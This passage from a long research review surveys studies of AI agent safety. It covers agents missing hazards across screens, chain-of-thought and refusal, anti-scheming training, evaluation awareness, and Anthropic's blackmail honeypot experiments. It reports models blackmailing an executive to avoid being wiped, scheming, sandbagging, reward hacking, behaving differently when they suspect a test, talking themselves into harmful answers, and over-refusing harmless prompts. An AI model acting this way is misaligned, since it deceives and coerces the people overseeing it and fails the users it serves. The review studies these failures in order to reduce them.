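Another experiment complicates the reading that the agent recognises the harm and fails to act on it. The researchers replayed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's runs up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking, then either let the agent continue or first asked it whether to submit. With reasoning, the question lowered harmful bookings from 75.9% to 64.4%. Nearly all of the reduction came from tasks where the site's own record, visible on that page, contained the fact about the person. In those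 tasks the rate fell from 64% to 37%. When the agent had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it mostly answered that the booking should go ahead, and the rate fell by only about four points.

So the agent had often lost track of the conflict by the final click. The test's set-up may be partly responsible. On each turn, the agent received its earlier replies and actions but none of its earlier reasoning, and it saw only the current screenshot and the two before it. If it had written a warning in its reasoning while reading the email, it would no longer have that warning when it reached the booking page.

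Zhou and colleagues reply that this can't explain the main result, because agents often went ahead even when the person's record was on screen as they confirmed. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 39.2% of those cases. Their argument is sound, but lost reasoning might still account for some of the difference between that rate and the 56% to 60% harm rate when the fact was in the email. Running the agents again with their earlier reasoning left in place would show how much. If lost reasoning does contribute, developers could reduce harm by having an agent keep a running list of the safety facts it has read.

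### Where the warning appears

The variants with a stated hazard also test separately whether it matters who gives a warning and where the agent reads it. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the harm in 58.3% of runs when the warning was in Wei's email, 14.4% when the user quoted Wei, and 7.6% when the user gave the warning directly. With reasoning, the rates were 16.4%, 1.9% and 2.2%. Most of the drop came from moving the same sentence from the email on the screen to the user's instruction, and changing the speaker had little effect. Location may not be the whole explanation, because a user who quotes a warning may also seem to be asking the agent to heed it.

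Developers train agents to resist prompt injections, and that training might make them discount on-screen text more generally. If so, it would be weakening another kind of safety training, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Whether the problem is specific to safety

An agent that overlooks Mei's pregnancy might overlook any fact it has to combine with another. To test this, Zhou and colleagues rewrote 47 of the physical-danger rules as ordinary limits. For example, a doctor's advice to stay below 2,500 metres became a booking cap that ruled out any tour above £250. The rest of the task stayed the same.

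| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Danger, only on screen | Danger, stated by user | Ordinary limit, only on screen | Ordinary limit, stated by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 82.3% | 7.8% | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| With reasoning | 52.6% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 38.5% |

When the limit appeared only on screen, the agent almost never respected it. It took account of dangers more often than budgets, but it struggled to combine facts from different screens in both cases.

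The researchers had decided in advance to compare how much stating each kind of limit helped. Without reasoning, stating a danger reduced violations by 74.5 points and stating an ordinary limit reduced them by 39.0. With reasoning, the reductions were 51.1 and 54.1 points, too close to tell apart. The comparison is also imperfect because the agent often treated a budget, which is an ordinary limit, as negotiable. In one case, it booked a climbing session for £120 and reported that the client's credit was £15 short.

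This suggests that developers may need more than additional safety examples. If an agent has trouble carrying facts of any kind from one screen to the next, training it to keep track of details such as budgets, dates and allergies might improve safety more than further training to refuse. SEAM doesn't test either kind of training.

### Harm split between a picture and its words

The facts can also come from a picture and its accompanying text. A photograph of a device with banknotes coming out of it is harmless, and so is the phrase "look like a million bucks", but together they suggest counterfeiting. This example comes from MuPHI, a benchmark that Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*. It contains 659 harmful combinations and 971 harmless ones, including some that keep the picture from a harmful combination but change the text.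 The researchers wanted each part to be clearly harmless because they had found that most of the individual pictures and texts in an earlier benchmark, from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), were labelled "borderline".

A model can do well on an easier test by reacting to the picture or the text alone. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn about such shortcuts in *CSR-Bench*, and *JOINTMMSAFE* reports accuracy above 90% when either the picture or the text gives a clear signal, but worse results when the meaning depends on both. A picture can also make a model's response less safe without changing the meaning of the request. *MSTS* (2025) rewrote 400 image-and-text prompts as text alone and found that models handled the text versions more safely. MiniCPM-2.6 also gave fewer answers that were safe only by accident (2.3% with text alone, compared with 9.0% with images).

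Saha and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts on MuPHI. The six open models described the picture and the words correctly in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76%. Asking them to reason step by step raised their average score by 1.5 points, while asking them to describe the picture and the text separately before considering them together raised it by 17.5. The same instructions gave much less consistent results on a collection of real memes.

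Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, looked for where inside a model the combination fails. They made pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one small part of an image. In one pair, a photograph of a railing on a cliff edge comes with the question of whether one can stand either "behind" the railing or "beyond" it. Three models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of those, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the traffic light was red.

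The researchers then copied internal activity from the safe version of an input into a run on the unsafe version, to see where this changed the verdict. The activity that mattered was at the altered word or region in early layers, at the text that followed in middle layers, and at the last position before the answer in later layers. When a model identified a hazard but not its significance, the information had not passed from the image to the text after it. Strengthening that connection corrected 32 of 59 such misses, compared with 18 for the best of four alternative methods. The models were only giving verdicts, not acting, so the failure was one of recognition.

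### Training a classifier to explain the combination

Training on labelled examples can produce high scores without teaching a model how the parts of an input combine. Saha and colleagues trained ProCap, an existing classifier for hateful memes, on memes about COVID-19. They measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, on which guessing scores about 50. ProCap scored 80.8 on other memes from the same collection, but 49.8 on political memes, 47.3 on Facebook's Hateful Memes and 41.4 on MuPHI. A general vision-language model fine-tuned on the same labels generalized better, averaging 62.7 on the three unfamiliar collections.

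The researchers' own method starts with a model fine-tuned on labels and adds reinforcement learning that also rewards its explanation. The reward is

*R* = *v* + λ*cq*,

where *v* is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, *q* is a language model's score for the explanation, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. The factor *c* is 1 when the verdict is correct and smaller when it is wrong, so that a fluent argument for the wrong answer earns less. To score well, an explanation has to cite evidence from both the picture and the words, connect them, and agree with the verdict. The scoring model doesn't see the picture, though, so it can't tell whether the description is true.

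When the researchers trained three models on each of three collections, scores on unfamiliar collections improved in all 27 comparisons, but only by an average of 2.5 points. This gain can't all be due to the reward for explanations, because the starting models had no reinforcement learning. Saha and colleagues found that rewarding correct verdicts accounted for much of the improvement in classification, while scoring the explanations mainly improved the explanations.

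Training on Hateful Memes had the opposite effect on carry-over. Scores on that collection rose by 8.9 points on average, but seven of the nine scores on other collections fell. One Qwen model gained 18.1 points on Hateful Memes and lost an average of 9.7 on the other collections. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels are the cause, and a model rewarded for justifying such labels may learn them more thoroughly. A developer who tested only on Hateful Memes would have chosen the version that carried over worst.

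### New combinations of known attacks

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that attack techniques gpt-oss-20b resisted one at a time could succeed when combined. Testing a model against each known technique separately may therefore overstate its safety.

Results are more encouraging for unfamiliar types of attack that don't combine separate facts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a small number of a model's internal components. Trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, almost the same as the 96.58% after training on three types. It refused about 10% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in both cases, so the narrower training didn't match the broader training by making the model more cautious. Other defences are less effective against unfamiliar requests,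 as Young found when testing guard models on newly written prompts.

None of these results shows whether training against single techniques protects a model from new combinations of them. Lake and Baroni's "jump" test suggests a way to find out. A developer with six known techniques could train a model on each one separately and on 10 of the 15 possible pairs, then test it on the other 5. Repeating this with fewer pairs in training would show how many pairs the model must be trained on before it handles the rest. The test would also need harmless requests in the same unusual forms.

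## Whether the written reasoning produces the safe action

A model can quote the right rule and describe the danger accurately even when something else causes its safe action. In that case, its safe behaviour may not carry over to new kinds of request. To find out whether the reasoning affects the action, a tester has to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes too.

### Removing, shortening and editing the reasoning

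The simplest check is to run the same requests with reasoning on and off. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this with four open models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, generating 32 answers to each prompt in each condition. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the majority outcome (refusal or compliance) stayed the same. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more often.

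Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought short and generated eight answers from the opening part of each. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first fifth of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model, where 0.2 is roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

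The outcome was often predictable even earlier, at the first token of the reasoning. A statistical classifier used each model's internal activations at that point to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This isn't necessarily a fault, because obvious cases need no deliberation. It is also compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that fixing the chain of thought makes the outcome vary less. The prompt seems to settle most cases, and the text a model happens to write can decide the outcome in the rest.

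Ri and colleagues also looked for sentences that changed the outcome. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. The rest nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text implied, so the written reasoning in these models does sometimes affect the answer as it appears to, but not often. All four models are of moderate size, and larger ones may differ.

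*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* suggests labelling the reasoning and the output of every turn separately as safe or unsafe, which takes less work in long conversations. The labels help identify which turns are worth editing, though they don't test whether the reasoning causes the output. An unsafe output after safe reasoning suggests that the model recognised the problem but failed to act on it. A safe output after unsafe reasoning is a warning sign that would be missed by measuring the refusal rate alone.

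### Training models not to scheme

The cause of good behaviour matters most when the training targets scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Training that appears to succeed might have removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it better, and the model's outward behaviour looks the same in both cases.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported using deliberative alignment to try to train models not to scheme. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

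The specification's first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Four supporting rules require the model to treat pressure to break the first rule as a violation of its core policy, report violations, assume that doubtful cases are violations, and refuse and escalate if it cannot comply. Four general principles tell it to share its reasoning and intentions with people, refer unclear principles to them, make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations, and accept no rationalisation for breaking the rules. The specification therefore explicitly requires the model to apply its safety reasoning to new kinds of request, though a model could learn to recite that requirement without meeting it.

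The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini against only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The 26 evaluations that followed covered other misconduct, such as sabotage, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They used more than 180 environments, ranging from software engineering to corporate work and strategic games. Different researchers had built these environments independently, using different methods.

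Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the models returning to the specification in each new environment. Testing that explanation would require comparing them with models trained on the same good behaviour but without the specification or the reasoning.

Some of the remaining failures were serious. The model sometimes acted covertly without considering the specification, and sometimes did so despite reasoning about it. Very occasionally, it invented a principle or badly misrepresented a real one.

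The researchers also tested whether the training could override an existing bad goal. They trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which also made it much more covert on unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training suppressed most of this behaviour, but when the researchers searched harder, they still found cases where the model broke the principles to pursue its hidden goal. This was an easy version of the problem, because they did not make the model resist the new training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* recommends studying models that do resist.

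Further training in general abilities such as coding weakened the effect slightly. The covert-action rate of o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still less than a tenth of the original 8.7%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions.

### Evaluation awareness

Some of the improvement may have come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one evaluation, o3 learned that it would not be deployed if it was found to be sandbagging, then had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging. It sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it inferred that it was being tested.

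Anti-scheming training raised the share of runs in which the model wrote about being evaluated from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To test whether these remarks affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. The model took covert actions more often when they removed the remarks and less often when they inserted them.

This awareness can also grow without safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a period of o3's training that taught general abilities and came before any safety training. Written awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during that period, although the training included no alignment environments. The model also reasoned more about graders, rewards and monitoring in general, even in an environment where its chains of thought did not get longer.

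The effect of evaluation awareness depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it wrote that a prompt tested its abilities than when it wrote that the prompt tested its safety. In one of OpenAI's sandbagging tests, reasoning about oversight and reward rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of the ability training and o3's release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

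A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used internal activations to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no written sign of awareness. The internal signal on a given prompt was almost unrelated to what the model wrote. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the two sets of prompts, but artificially adding it made four of the models write more about being tested.

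Deleting the written remarks may therefore leave the behaviour intact. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in what looked like tests. They then regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still showed the habit 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model showed it 65.3 points more often.

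Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by intervening inside the model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic suppressed an internal feature of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues cite another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

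### How much of the fall is carry-over

The published rates put an upper limit on how much of the anti-scheming result could be due to the model writing that it is being tested. The worst case, in the last column, assumes that every run in which the trained model mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, and adds those runs to the covert actions that did occur. It also assumes that both rates cover the same mix of tests.

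| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Runs mentioning a test after training | Worst case without those mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 5.8% |

Even then, o3's rate would have fallen by 8.1 points, or 64% of the measured fall, and o4-mini's by 2.9 points, or 35%. The true shares are probably much higher, since few of those runs are likely to have ended in covert actions. Because the tests differ so much from the training environments, that part of the fall is carry-over unless the models recognised the tests without mentioning them.

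There is no comparable limit for awareness that the model doesn't write down. *Metagaming matters* reports a test in which the model is under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of ability training and o3's release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now acted well for good reasons or still had bad reasons and had stopped writing them down.

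Anti-scheming training reduced deception less in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use than in OpenAI's main evaluations. In these conversations, which included cases where the model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a 55% reduction, compared with 97% in the main evaluations. The two tests use different methods, and OpenAI does not fully understand the gap, but the 55% figure is the better guide to the effect on everyday use.

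### Reasoning that talks a model out of refusing

Reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark before that training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

In a substantial share of these failures, the model justified complying in its reasoning, then did so. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so, and supplied the plan. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had already written in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

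Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses by having the model rewrite each sentence that argued for complying until it no longer did so, leaving all the earlier reasoning unchanged. In 102 cases that they had checked by hand, the original sentences strengthened an internal signal associated with compliance and weakened one associated with perceived harm. The replacements barely changed either signal. The excuses therefore affected the model's internal state, but this experiment did not measure how often each one changed the final answer. In a further experiment, strengthening the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse led to more refusals.

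A little safety training greatly reduced the problem. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model then refused more than 95% of the harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its scores in mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, it still wrote an excuse for complying but did not act on it. Such an excuse can therefore precede either a harmful answer or a refusal, depending on the model.

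Training on more of this data can increase over-refusal. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same data raised compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered refusals of harmless ones from 44.9% to 14.8%. Training on refusals with no real reasoning can cause even more over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

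### Agents facing household hazards

An agent's reasoning can't prevent a harm that the agent never considers. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models control a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. For example, closing a microwave is normally harmless but becomes dangerous if a cat is in the door's path. The only safe response in each scene is to decline, and the simulator records whether the harm occurs.

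Ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when they did not have to act on them. When the models controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of runs. SEAM found a similar gap between recognising a danger and acting on it.

The table shows how often harm occurred under four versions of the agents' instructions, averaged over all twelve models.

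| Statement about the scene | Written reasoning | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.5% |
| None | Before acting | 41.0% |
| Everything in the images is real | After acting | 37.4% |
| People, babies and animals are living beings, not dolls | After acting | 30.4% |

Written reasoning made no clear difference. Each rate is based on about 3,300 runs, so a gap of 1.5 points is about what chance could produce. For models with a built-in reasoning mode, Chang and colleagues kept it on low throughout, so the comparison did not switch reasoning off entirely. The experiment measures the effect of adding a short written note, not the effect of longer reasoning or of training on a safety policy.

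The agents' notes suggest why so little changed. In 48.7% of the harmful runs under the third version, the agent neither mentioned the person, animal or object at risk nor described the source of danger as a hazard. In another 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of seeing a danger. Fable, by contrast, noticed some danger in 67.6% of its harmful runs and went ahead. In one of these runs, it kept the arm clear of a baby but put medicine within the baby's reach.

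The reminder about living beings cut harm by seven points and raised safe refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%. Chang and colleagues think it prompted the agents to look for possible victims. It may also have made the scenes more believable, since agents without any such statement often called the baby a doll. The experiment can't separate the two effects. If the agents acted more safely because the scenes seemed more real, that would be a form of evaluation awareness.

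### Unsafe answers inherited from the base model

After deliberative alignment, some of a model's unsafe answers may come from behavior it learned before that training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tested this by training six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. Reasoning from the safest of the stronger models did not always produce the safest small models.

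The trained models were inconsistent. When the researchers generated eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. To see where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers fed each prompt and response through both the trained model and its base model, the version before safety training. They compared the two models' internal activations at the last token:

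similarity = (*h*₁ · *h*₀) / (|*h*₁| |*h*₀|),

where *h*₁ is the trained model's activation and *h*₀ the base model's. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Similarity tended to be higher for unsafe responses, which suggests that safety training had changed the model's handling of them less.

The remedy is to generate eight responses and use the one with the lowest similarity. On three benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% compared with generating a single response. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22% to 48%. Picking one of the eight at random made little difference. The remedy barely helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the inconsistency may be a side effect of adding reasoning.

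The method needs eight times as many responses, and before reinforcement learning it lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general-knowledge test. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. The training added refusals with policy reasoning, so low similarity may simply indicate a refusal, whether or not the request deserved one. Testing the method on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show how far this is true.

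The reasoning training still reduced the success rate of PAIR, the automated jailbreak, on two of the six models, from 88% to 68% on one and from 68% to 18% on the other.

### When reasoning changes the outcome

Reasoning has helped most when a model must work to identify the harm or the relevant rule. For example, o1 had to decipher a message before it could apply its policy. GPT-5.5 gained most from extra reasoning on SafePyramid's invented policies, and SEAM's agents had to connect facts from different pages. When a single message makes the harm plain, as in much of the testing by Ri and colleagues, the model can often decide how to respond as it reads. More reasoning then helps little and can produce a justification for complying.

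Training on mathematics and code teaches a model to keep working until it has an answer, which may be why some models look for an interpretation of a harmful request that lets them help. Training on examples of safety reasoning teaches a model that the work can properly end in a refusal.

Sound reasoning also has to keep its effect until the model answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several reasoning models, an internal refusal signal stayed strong through the middle of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. Disabling certain attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, strengthened the signal at those tokens and cut the attack success rate in poorly aligned models to below 10%. In such models, repairing the step from reasoning to answer may help more than adding safety reasoning.

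A developer can test whether a model's stated rule helps cause its refusals by applying Yong and Bach's method to a held-out harm category. Wherever the model states a rule and then refuses, the developer would regenerate that sentence until it no longer contains the rule, let the model continue, and count how often it still refuses. Regenerating an unrelated sentence would show how much the editing itself changes the refusal rate. If refusals drop only when the rule is missing, the rule helped cause them. If they don't drop, the model may still be safe on that category, but its stated rule is no evidence that it would apply a similar rule to the next one.

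## Training on reasons as well as examples

A developer can include reasons in the training data, so that the model learns why an action is wrong as well as learning to decline it. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good conduct helped a little on their own and a lot when they also explained the conduct. It is less clear whether the explanations themselves caused the larger improvement.

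### The blackmail test

The test comes from Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study. In one version, an agent has the goal of serving American interests and can read and send a company's email. It learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. The agent could try to stop the wipe by threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

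Kutasov and colleagues mostly report an average over three such scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They call these honeypots because each offers the agent an unethical way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

They considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded this conduct, training in abilities such as coding might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered agent tasks, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. When they ran a scaled-down version of the company's post-training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off early, so the training was not causing the problem.

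Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research much more often when the agent in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction.

### Examples with and without reasons

Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. To make the training data, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the agent did not take the unethical option.

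They then changed how they generated the responses. The most successful version added a system prompt instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, much as deliberative alignment removes its specification. The agents in these examples still declined but spent more effort on the ethics. In one, the agent objects that the company is judging it by an unfair measure, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to raise the matter through proper channels. In an example generated without the instruction, the agent rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences at the end of a long analysis of its goals.

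In the last dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked the model for advice. These were ordinary chats in which the model only had to answer.

| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, agent declines | 30 million | 15% |
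| Near-copies, agent declines and weighs the ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, agent declines and weighs the ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice closed almost the whole gap with one twenty-eighth as much data, if the 85 million tokens of near-copies count as full coverage. It also did better than the near-copies on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

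The reasoning carried over from chat to tool use and from advising to acting, but less clearly to a new kind of harm. To generate the advice data, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. Although the dilemmas looked nothing like the test, they taught principles chosen with that failure in mind. A developer who had not yet discovered the failure could not have targeted the data so well.

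### How Anthropic produced the advice

The process had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message and any system prompt.
4. Have Claude revise the draft, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
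5. Generate an answer with an added instruction to respond in line with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Anthropic used Sonnet 4 for the drafting because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct it was trying to remove.

In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks Claude about a rule that staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The company adopted the rule after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. The architect is considering raising the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number, because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision. It then suggests finding out why the earlier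 response failed, allowing faster automation for steps that are easy to reverse, and approving some responses in advance.

The final rewrite (step 6) mattered most. Without it, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below Sonnet 4's starting rate of 22%. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full process's result.

Extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, was off in all these datasets, so the "reasoning" that Kutasov and colleagues credit is the explanation the user can read. Their result therefore doesn't show that training a hidden chain of thought on a policy would work as well. Training on the advice did change how the model deliberated as an agent, at least in the published example. Before training, a model that chose blackmail called it an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because shutdown would end its mission. After training, a model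 facing the same shutdown listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulation to preserve itself, and accepted the company's decision.

### Constitution documents and stories

A model can also learn the constitution from documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, then fine-tuned them on a small set of general chats. Models learned the facts less well when the same content was in question-and-answer form. They suggest that a model has already learned to take in facts from documents, whereas chat examples may teach it to make up answers about itself.

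They also generated fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. A story can give a character's reasons for acting, which a record of actions leaves out. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations with users, and none was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot scenarios by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

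Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on the advice left far less misconduct, but the two experiments started from different models and used different measures, so the results don't show which method works better. When the researchers followed the documents with good harmlessness examples and then reinforcement learning, the improvement lasted and misconduct continued to fall.

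OpenAI had less success with documents about aligned AIs in general. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of articles and stories that show an AI choosing to act well and include its reasons for rejecting the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model did no better on realistic agent tests than one trained without the documents, except that it blackmailed less. A model trained on documents about AIs that behave badly also blackmailed less. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may have helped by making alignment more salient. It gave the models no safety training, so the experiment can't show whether the documents would have strengthened such training, as documents apparently did at Anthropic.

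A model can also state the views its training documents taught without those views controlling what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to hack would then not make it misaligned in other ways. The model defended this view even in debate, but after it learned to hack, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their own models, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

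### Tools the model never uses

Anthropic also changed the environments it used for harmlessness reinforcement learning. The existing ones covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with little or no system prompt. The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made the request acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and a human was present in every conversation.

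Mixing these environments with the originals made honeypot misconduct fall faster during training, a gain that Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant. A model that has practised refusing only when no tools are listed may learn that the rules of chat don't apply when tools are listed. Including tools with ordinary harmful requests would weaken that association. The measure is attractive because it takes developers little work. However, the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time, so the tools may account for only part of the gain. Training one copy with the tools alone and another with the prompts alone would separate the two effects.

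### Whether the reasons caused the gain

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their comparison of the near-copies supports this, since both sets showed agents declining but only one included detailed reasons. The gap remained when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

In the ablation of the advice data, training on the answers from step 5 without the final rewrite had almost no effect. Those answers were already supposed to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma nearly always includes reasons, so having reasons in the data was evidently not enough. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons, but it could also have changed the advice itself, its tone or how much it deferred to the people responsible.

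The plain near-copies may also have been an unusually weak comparison. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs, so training it on typical responses of that kind taught it little. Examples written under a new instruction differed more from its usual responses, regardless of the reasons they contained.

Anthropic's instruction to think ethically might also have worked partly through features of the responses other than the reasons they gave. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use that contained no written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated the records to include harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test related to Anthropic's, the trained model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs, compared with 4.6% before training. Deleting every harmful step from the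 records lowered the rate only to 24.6%, while training on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start gave 15.5%. The prompt used to generate the data therefore affected the trained model even after the harmful steps were removed. Dixit used a single prompt for each test scenario, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

Another detail in Anthropic's appendix suggests that some of the benefit comes from the contrast between prompt and response rather than from reasons. One of the instructions the researchers tried began "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". They report that placing it in front of well-behaved responses during training lowered misconduct by more, because the model learned to behave well despite a prompt that encouraged the opposite.

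A direct test would compare training on the rewritten advice with training on two altered versions of it. One would keep the recommendation but replace the explanation with neutral detail of the same length. The other would keep the recommendation and the explanation's length and style but give irrelevant reasons. If only the effect of training on the unaltered version carried over to the honeypots, the content of the reasons would be responsible.

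### Attempts by other researchers

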